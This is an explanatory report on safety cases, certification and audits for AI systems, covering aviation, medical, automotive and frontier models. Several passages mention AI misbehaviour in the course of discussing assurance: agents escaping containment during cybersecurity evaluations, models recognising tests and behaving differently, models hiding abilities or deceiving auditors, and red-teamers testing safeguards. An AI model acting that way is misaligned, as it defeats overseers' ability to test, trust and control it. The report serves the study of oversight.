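| 2. A radiologist reads every scan within an hour | Tests of the timer, and three months of queue logs | Staffing stays as it was in those months |
| 3. With that limit, at most 0.4 percent of missed bleeds lead to harm | Published studies of delayed treatment, and the judgement of the hospital's neurosurgeons | The patients in the studies resemble the hospital's own |
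| 4. Scans the program is not meant for go to a person | A test with children's scans and scans with contrast dye, and the rule for unassessed scans | The test covers the oddities that staff will meet |

The argument joins the first three sub-claims by multiplying their figures, which gave 0.2 harmed patients a year. The hospital needs the fourth sub-claim because the other figures hold only for scans like those in the test.

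The evidence for sub-claim 1 is fairly good. A program that missed exactly 5 percent of bleeds would do this well only about 3 percent of the time. If the hospital had relied on the model alone, it would have needed something like the run of 299 bleeds with no misses.

Sub-claim 3 is much weaker. To establish it by counting cases, the hospital would have to observe about 750 missed bleeds without one harmed patient, which would take 15 years at 50 misses a year. The sub-claim therefore depends on data from other hospitals' patients and on the surgeons' opinion. A reviewer with limited time should probably spend most of it on this sub-claim, although the test of the model looks more technical and will attract more attention.

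The case fails if the timer stops when a radiologist opens a scan. On a busy night, radiologists with a dozen timers about to run out can open each scan for a second and come back to read it later. The queue logs would show that staff opened every scan within the hour, but the patient with the missed bleed might still wait until morning. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. To remove it, the hospital could go back over the three months it has already logged and compare the time until the radiologist opened each scan with the time until they filed a report.

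### Building the case for a learned component

Sub-claim 1 is about the learned component, and a single test result leaves a lot unexplained, such as where the scans came from and who chose them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for gathering the missing information. The safety team works through the stages with the developers, returning to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

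The team begins with scoping, deciding which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. This depends on the setting. If a clinician will independently check every result of a cancer-screening model, less of the system's safety relies on the model.

Next, the team turns those requirements into ones it can test a model against. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians correctly from 50 metres before a crossing. They translate this into a requirement that each box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

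The third stage is data management. The team writes requirements for the data, then collects separate sets for developing the model, for the developers' own testing and for final verification. It also checks the data against the requirements. For the brain-bleed program, someone would notice at this stage that the scans included very few small subarachnoid bleeds.

In the fourth stage, the developers train the model, test it and record why they chose that type of model and those settings. The fifth stage is verification on data that the developers have not used. In the sixth, the team puts the model into the wider system and tests the two together. A model that passed verification could still fail here, for example because the hospital's network compresses the scans before the program receives them.

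Each stage ends with an argument template in GSN, which the team fills in with its own evidence. The full method produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a worked example for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The brake's operating conditions were deliberately minimal, so a real car would need far more paperwork.

AMLAS does not cover the system around the model. A developer using it records in the case, as an assumption, that the system's safety requirements are correct. A supplier could therefore produce a faultless AMLAS case for the brain-bleed model and sell the model to a hospital with no cap on waiting times. AMLAS is also mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, so it leaves out most of what matters in a chatbot. A hospital that buys its model can do little of stages three and four itself, so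 it would have to ask the supplier for the evidence from those stages before signing the contract.

Waymo has the advantage of controlling both the model and the car. Its safety case's top claim is that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and it sorts hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and running the service. UL 4600, an American standard that the National Academies committee cites as a good example, calls for this kind of reasoning behind every claim about an autonomous product. Waymo has published its method, though not the whole case, and has had outside auditors review its safety-case programme. Such an audit can show that a company follows the process it describes, but outsiders can't tell from what Waymo has published whether the argument for the latest release is sound.

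### Arguments for frontier models

Safety cases came to frontier models in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published a framework for writing them. The developer first lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and states its assumptions about how people will use the model. It then breaks the system into parts and argues that neither the parts nor their combination will cause those outcomes. Clymer and his colleagues sorted the possible arguments by what makes the system safe.

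The simplest safety argument is that the model is incapable of the harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, helped write a template for applying this argument to hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could add to cyber risk, such as helping an unskilled attacker write malicious code. It chooses test tasks that stand in for each, runs the model on them, and argues that a model with such low scores could not do the real tasks. The argument fails if the testers did not get the model's best performance. It also stops holding as models improve. Agents have since broken out of their containment during cybersecurity evaluations, so a developer could hardly use this template for a leading model now.

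The next argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. In a 2025 example by Clymer and several other researchers, a developer pays experts to try to get past a model's safeguards and records how much effort it takes. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before putting in that much effort. This estimate is largely guesswork, because nobody can survey people who are planning attacks.

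The third is that the model could cause harm and nothing would stop it, but it can be trusted not to. This is the hardest to support, because evidence about behaviour comes mostly from tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a further possibility, in which developers defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

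Developers will probably need these arguments roughly in this order as their models become more capable, so their evidence will be weakest when the possible harm is greatest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, describes a safety case as having a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and recommends that developers start writing and sharing such cases. But it concedes that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

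Feakins and colleagues think this work has borrowed the name of safety cases without enough of the method. They object mainly to how late the cases start. Aerospace engineers start the case with the design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. They consider an engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout, and tests, such as checking how the propellers withstand bird strikes, are only one step. Frontier cases mostly begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe to release because the developer could not find anything wrong with it.

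That criticism is largely fair, but a safety case for a model has to rely more on testing than one for an aircraft. An aircraft engineer can say which design decision stops a crack from spreading, while a model developer usually can't say which training decision stops a model from deceiving its users. Some decisions made before training still have predictable effects. For example, developers can leave material about chemical weapons out of the training data, or avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case started before training would record why they did or did not do so.

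### What developers and reviewers do now

OpenAI has moved the safety case earlier, into training. On 28 September 2026, during a pause in training its most capable models, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company was introducing safety cases and would require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

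In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (2026) describes who challenges a safety case under the September guidelines. A colleague writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security vulnerability, a plan to pause the affected training takes effect.

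A single veto is more power than most of the posts in established fields have. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, an arrangement that IEC 61508 would not normally allow for the most critical functions.

Anthropic publishes something close to a safety case. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from its models acting against their developers' intentions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims that combine all three types of argument. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly (inability), that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely (trust), and that it would probably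 mitigate most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment (safeguards). It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Claude, the company's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. The review may well catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy, because Claude's trustworthiness is the question being assessed.

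METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

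The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic can use this result to judge how long the conclusion will hold. If the case depends mostly on limited capability, it will weaken with each new model, even if the other evidence stays the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

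METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and also drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Paperwork that assumes its conclusion

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped near a pipe carrying very hot air. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity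 to discover the danger. The company had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. The people writing the case thought they were documenting something everyone already knew. The Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ, a company acting as independent adviser, failed to stop them.

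Anthropic makes a similar inference in its report. One of its four sub-claims against undetected misalignment is that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable evidence as one of four, and Anthropic doesn't treat it as decisive. But past experience is weaker evidence here than it was for the Nimrod, because models change more from one to the next than the aircraft did between flights.

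Feakins and colleagues reply that "paper safety" of this kind comes from writing the case as a formality at the end. They argue that if the team builds the case from the hazard analysis from the start, it guides the design. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who run the system. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. These replies are sensible, but the Nimrod case went wrong in an industry with decades of experience and a paid outside checker. A technology company writing its first safety case lacks that experience and usually has no outside checker.

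### Confirmation bias

Leveson made a more general objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. She argued that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. Independent reviewers can do the same after reading a persuasive document. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis, and count it as evidence of safety if a determined attempt fails. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similar worries about how writing a safety case affects developers' thinking, and would have them concentrate on collecting evidence.

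Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history does not show that using the two together would fail. OpenAI's dissent report is a similar idea on a smaller scale. Its value depends on whether a dissent has ever stopped a run, and OpenAI could easily publish that information.

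### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody really knows whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson found that most papers on them gave opinions or instructions for writing them, with hardly any data on whether they work. Britain has had no offshore accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but that record can't isolate the effect of the safety case, because disasters of that size were already rare, Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the government moved offshore safety to a different regulator. American airliners reached their very low accident rate mainly under detailed rules, without safety cases of the British kind. The US Navy's submarine safety programme also works differently from the British system, and no submarine it has certified has sunk since it began in 1963.

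Supporters can fairly answer that most other safety methods have not had a controlled trial either, and that serious accidents are too rare for one. Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment by planting known errors in a set of safety cases and counting how many reviewers found with and without the GSN diagrams. This would show whether reviewing safety cases catches mistakes, though not whether safety cases save lives.

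### How sure is sure enough?

A regulator or board will want to know how much confidence a safety case deserves. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of the hospital's four sub-claims. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be about 81 percent sure that all four hold (0.95⁴). If the doubts overlap in other ways, the figure could be from 80 to 95 percent. With 40 such sub-claims and independent doubts, it would be about 13 percent.

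Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate an overall confidence score. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of them and found that each could give implausible answers, such as high confidence in a case with an obvious gap. A group at Carnegie Mellon suggested counting defeaters instead, so that a reviewer reports having ruled out, say, eight of ten known doubts. This describes the reviewer's work more accurately, but it leaves out doubts that nobody has thought of.

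The chance that the whole argument is wrong also limits how low a risk anyone can claim. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set this out in 2010:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer argues that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. A reviewer is 95 percent sure the argument is sound and thinks the chance would be 1 in 10 if it is not. (These figures are also invented.) The overall chance is then 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 1 in 200. Almost all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, so a better test score that lowered the developer's figure to 1 in a million would make almost no difference.

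The same doubt makes little difference to the hospital. If the case is sound, the program harms 0.2 patients a year, and if the cap fails completely, it harms one. With 95 percent confidence in the case, the expected harm is 0.24 patients a year. The hospital would also discover the failure within a few years and could change the rules. An imperfect safety case is much more useful when the system's owner can survive an error in it.

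Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, builds on this weakness to criticise a popular proposal under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He also thinks that safety cases for releasing a model ignore other dangers, such as a rival stealing it before release. He prefers immediate limits on using AI in AI research, and wants a science of risk assessment to develop in the meantime.

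Better safety cases could answer some of these objections. OpenAI's guidelines already cover training as well as release, and a case could include theft among its hazards. Westover's point about pressure is harder to answer. If no developer can make a convincing case for its next model, a strict reviewer has to stop all of them, and few institutions have ever been willing to do that. Westover acknowledges that his own proposal needs risk assessment too, and he worries that a safety-case regime might pause development for too long. Giving in to pressure and pausing for too long are opposite failures, but both would follow from having no agreed standard for a convincing case.

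### Signs of a weak case

A reviewer can find many of the faults above without being an expert in the model. These are the signs to look for:

- The top claim has no version number, no place or no limit on the risk. "The system is safe" can't be wrong in any way that a test would reveal.
- Evidence hangs directly from a claim. Ask the writers to say aloud why the one supports the other. If they need several minutes, the missing argument was probably a difficult one.
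- The writers started after the design was final, and can't name anything they changed as a result of the case.
- All the evidence is favourable. Real testing of a real system nearly always turns up something awkward.
- The case relies on a good record from an earlier version, or from another site, and does not explain why the record still applies.
- Nobody is responsible for an important assumption. For the hospital's staffing assumption, someone should be able to say who will notice when two radiologists leave.
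- The same people, or the same model, produced the evidence and reviewed it.
- The most detailed part is about the component that was easiest to measure. In the hospital's case, 40 pages on catch rates and a paragraph on the harm from delay would be a bad sign.
- The writers can't say what result would have made them withdraw the case.

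## Getting a system certified or independently assessed

Few people who depend on a system read its safety case. Airline passengers, patients and most buyers rely instead on a written statement from an assessor outside the company who has examined the system and found that it meets certain requirements. How far they can trust that statement depends largely on what the assessor examined.

### Products, processes and assessors

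A product certificate, such as an airliner's type certificate, records that a particular design met specific requirements. In the United States, the brain-bleed program would need a similar clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which compares this kind of software with a product already on sale. Suppliers of bleed detectors commonly test against a goal of catching 80 percent of bleeds, so clearance alone wouldn't show that the program catches the 95 percent the hospital requires, although the published test results might.

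A management-system certificate covers how an organisation works. An auditor reads the organisation's procedures, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow those procedures. The best-known such standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality. The certificate shows that the company has an orderly way of finding and correcting its mistakes, but not that its product is safe, since a well-documented design can still be a poor one.

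Accreditation applies to the assessor rather than to any particular product. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory or certification company is competent and impartial in a specified kind of work, and some schemes also certify individual assessors. Without accreditation, a buyer can judge a certificate only by the issuer's reputation.

An "ISO certified" badge on a supplier's website usually refers to the company's management system, so a hospital should not treat it as evidence about the model.

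### How aviation certifies conventional software

Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for software, so it shows clearly where learned components don't fit. Regulators certify aircraft and equipment, not software by itself. The manufacturer has to show that it developed the software with care proportionate to the harm the software could do. Engineers express this level of care as a development assurance level from A to E, which the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches to five classes of hazard.

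| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement in the code |
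| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No coverage target |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No coverage target |

DO-178C, the standard that American and European manufacturers normally follow for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Someone other than the author has to confirm 30 of the level A objectives, but only two of those at level D.

Under DO-178C, engineers derive high-level software requirements from the system requirements. They then use those to derive low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. At levels A to C, a reviewer must be able to trace all the source code back to low-level requirements, and those back to the high-level ones. Engineers must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody asked for.

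Engineers also write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the left and right landing-gear legs are both compressed. At level C, one test with both legs compressed is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B needs a second test, in which reverse thrust is not allowed. Level A needs three tests to show that each leg can change the outcome by itself: both legs compressed, only the left, and only the right.

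The Airbus that ran off the runway in Warsaw had logic much like this, and that logic would have passed all three tests. Compliance with DO-178C shows that the code does what the requirements state. A separate standard, ARP4754, covers whether those requirements are right for the aircraft.

### Why this fails for trained weights

A small neural network might use a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of the runway. The program that runs the network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers. Engineers can trace every line of the loop to the requirement to calculate the network's output correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a specific requirement.

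The coverage measure fails as well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which all want to certify machine learning systems. They point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. In conventional code, incomplete coverage can reveal a function that nobody asked for, but a network that has learned to recognise bears by the snow behind them contains no extra line of code for a coverage test to find.

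DO-178C is still useful for the code that runs the network. The FAA expects conventional methods to work down to the definition of the network, so engineers can use them to show that the aircraft's computer runs the trained network faithfully, but not that the network itself is good.

### Learning assurance and the machine learning constituent

EASA's solution, which it calls learning assurance, moves much of the detailed checking from the code to the data and the training. EASA set it out in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

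For the runway network, the manufacturer would first define the operating conditions, such as runway types, lighting and weather. It would write requirements for the images, check that the labels are correct and that the images cover those conditions, and keep a separate set for testing. It would record which data and settings produced each version of the network, so that an investigator could look for the cause of a wrong answer. After testing the network, it would estimate how much worse the network might do on images outside the test set. Finally, it would freeze the network, convert it to run on the aircraft's slower computer, and show that the conversion had not changed its behaviour.

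The existing process divides an aircraft into systems and each system into items of hardware and software. To fit this work into that process, EASA added a level between systems and items, called the machine learning constituent. A constituent is a bounded group of items that includes at least one trained model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. In the runway example, it would include the software that crops the image and the filter that smooths the estimates. The manufacturer can write a requirement for the constituent, such as a maximum error in metres, which it could not do for an individual model weight. Everything outside the constituent stays under the existing standards.

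EASA also sorts applications by how much authority the software has, on a scale separate from the assurance levels. At Level 1, the software assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees and can override it. Level 3 is advanced automation, with a person watching remotely or nobody involved. A Level 1 system could still need a strict assurance level if the pilot had no other way to notice that its advice was wrong.

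The concept paper is guidance, and its limits are fairly strict. Under the 2024 issue, EASA will at first accept only constituents that contain no level A or B items. If the model learned without labelled examples, the limit is level D. EASA says it set these limits because it does not yet have acceptable ways to meet some of its own objectives for the most critical uses.

The objective on unseen data, for example, is hard to meet. Mathematicians can derive an upper limit on how often a trained model will be wrong on new data from the same source, but for large networks this limit is often too high to be useful. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement of the final report lists this problem among the three main topics. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*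 (Werner, 2026), it is still an open question how developers should meet many of the objectives, because EASA does not specify the tools or processes.

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with specifications for what it calls trustworthy AI, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

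On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes another idea in the draft, which is to use the declared operating conditions as a substitute for traceability. Because engineers can't show which requirement produced an output, they would instead show that it occurred in conditions they had prepared for.

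The other idea is that a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within limits that exclude the most catastrophic failures. Certification has traditionally given no credit for the accidents a system prevents. The same problem arises for the 950 hospital patients who get help sooner, and it seems reasonable to count them. The risk is that a manufacturer can make an optimistic estimate of the benefit before the system has flown, and then do less work to check that estimate.

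### The joint standard

EASA's specifications will set out what a manufacturer has to achieve, and an industry standard is supposed to explain how. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been working on that standard in a joint committee since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. If EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration both accept it, as they accept DO-178C, manufacturers could do the work once for both.

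The standard was still a draft in early December 2026. A first ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

The first version covers only models that developers train on labelled examples (supervised learning) and then freeze. Its highest assurance level is C, so a manufacturer whose hazard assessment leads to level A or B can't use it. It also leaves out information security and human factors. A report on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, is due in June 2027. Until then, a controller trained this way, like the delivery drone's, has no comparable standard.

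Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. They also report that EASA feared the draft would arrive too late for the European rules, while the FAA thought it focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on the resulting model.

### The American position

The FAA has not proposed any rules specifically for machine learning. In its roadmap, the agency commits to using existing aviation requirements except where they prove inadequate, starting with low-risk uses and learning from real projects. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and treats learning AI as a research topic. The FAA also warns against describing AI as a copilot or crew member, because this obscures the designer's responsibility for it.

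The main example so far is a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow calculation with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results. They then agreed on an issue paper, which records how one applicant will show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was only part of a larger program. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own success, and a level D function is easier to certify than a more critical one.

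For future projects, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model. These include how closely its outputs match the correct ones, how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions, and how much a small change in the input alters the output. An industry speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* goes further, arguing that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour, whether or not it contains a neural network.

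The FAA has a point, since a developer can follow every step of a good process and still train a poor model. Judging the finished model works well at level D, where a modest test can show enough. No practical test is long enough for level A, so the evidence for these most critical functions has to come partly from the process or from protection around the model. But learning assurance, the process route, has no service record yet. Regulators trust DO-178C largely because aircraft with software developed under it have flown for decades with few accidents caused by coding errors.

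*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report the FAA released that June, covers safeguards placed around the model. One is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, conventionally verified monitor watches the learned component and switches to a safe backup when necessary. The report also recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, which goes further than the roadmap's plan to rely on existing requirements where possible. The research ended in September 2024, so the report is less current than its release date suggests.

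A second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), was published in July by a team mostly from GE Aerospace. The team imagined a system that uses three cameras and neural networks to steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, and assumed it needed level A. Instead of following a list of objectives, they argued that the system has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people need. Correctness means that the system does what the definition states in the conditions it will foreseeably meet. Innocuity means that anything else it does is harmless.

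This is close to a safety case. Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show for a neural network, since nobody can list everything the network does besides what it is meant to do. Paul and colleagues found the approach promising but said it needs more work. The report states that it is not FAA policy, and nobody has certified a real aircraft this way.

### Standards for road vehicles

The car industry divides the problem among several standards. The table shows how four of them apply to a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at sunset.

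| Standard | What it covers | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A loose cable froze the camera's picture |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without any fault, including foreseeable misuse | The camera worked, but low sun blinded it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their training data | Hardly any training images showed people against low sun |
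| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle | Nobody had argued that the car was safe enough to drive at sunset |

A component with an ISO 26262 certificate could therefore still be dangerous in any of the other three ways. ISO/PAS 8800 dates from December 2024. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it with a draft called ISO 22440, which covers AI in functional safety more generally and has an appendix on qualifying AI tools.

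These standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands them. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no official approves a new model before it goes on sale. The software in an American car, unlike an airliner's, may therefore have had no outside assessment. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before it is sold.

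### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Who carries out the assessment depends on what the system is used for.

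For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or scoring borrowers, the provider does the assessment itself. The CE mark on a recruitment tool will therefore not mean that an outsider has assessed it. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

If the AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body under other EU law, that body also checks the AI requirements. The brain-bleed program would normally be in this group, because EU medical device law puts diagnostic software above the lowest risk class. Aircraft and cars are instead covered by their own regulations, which have to take account of the Act's requirements. EASA issued NPA 2025-07 in response to that duty.

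The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that providers would follow were late. So as of December 2026, no provider needs a high-risk assessment under the Act yet, but the brain-bleed program still needs to be assessed as a medical device.

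### What a developer of general-purpose models can certify

A frontier developer can get its management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. The developer must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the developer states which it applies and why it leaves out the rest. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

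Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. METR's later criticism of Anthropic's risk report is consistent with the certification, because an auditor checks whether a company has a process for assessing risk, not whether the assessment would detect a model that was deceiving its developers.

Developers can also certify their information security, and a company that builds a narrow product on a general-purpose model can have that product assessed for its stated use. According to mefby's summary, EASA's latest draft allows off-the-shelf language models in aviation but strictly limits how critical their function can be.

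Nobody can credibly certify that a general-purpose model is safe for every use. A certifier would need agreed requirements, a defined range of uses, and a test with a meaningful pass mark, none of which exists yet. A tester can at most attest to a much narrower claim, for example that a specific version refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests on a certain date.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need a certificate. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can appoint independent experts to examine a model. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which outside evaluators should normally test such a model unless a similar one has already proved safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The second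 exception could matter a lot, since few organisations can do this work.

### Auditing frontier developers

Several researchers want audits that cover the developer as well as the model. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and many co-authors proposed that auditors use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They described four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The audits would include models that a company uses only internally, which an assessment tied to public release would miss.

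How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss important problems.

| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The public model | How it responds, with its safeguards on, to the questions the auditor thinks of |
| A version without safeguards | What it could do for someone who got past them |
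| Its written reasoning, its weights and the means to retrain it | Whether it hides abilities or behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Internal documents, incident logs and staff | Whether the company does what it claims |
| The same access again, months later | Whether the findings still hold |

METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring illustrate the fourth row, because they came from examples in the internal version of the risk report. An auditor with access only to the model would not have seen those examples.

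Developers have reasonable grounds to limit access, since weights can be stolen and auditors may work for several competitors. Auditors can address most of these concerns by working on the developer's computers and signing confidentiality agreements. Their independence is harder to secure. In a voluntary audit, the developer usually chooses the auditor, decides what to show and may be able to block publication. Fixed fees, as for Germany's checking engineers, would help with the problem of developers choosing their auditors, but only a law could give an auditor the right to see something the developer wants to hide.

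Existing laws require little certification or independent assessment of machine learning systems. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit.

### Certifying before there is agreement

One objection to certification is that it makes methods hard to change. Once a regulator has accepted a method, a manufacturer has to persuade the regulator again before using a better one. Aviation standards have been slow to develop. DO-178B came out in 1992 and its successor in 2011, and the joint committee will have spent about seven years on a first standard for frozen, supervised models.

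Defenders of standards reply that a good standard sets the objectives and leaves the methods open. DO-178C does this to some extent, and the overarching properties would do it more. Standards can also expire. The "PAS" in ISO/PAS 8800 means that the document is provisional. It was published with less consensus than a full standard, and ISO has to convert or withdraw it within about six years. These replies are convincing for aircraft and cars but weaker for frontier models, because chatbots have been in wide use for less than six years.

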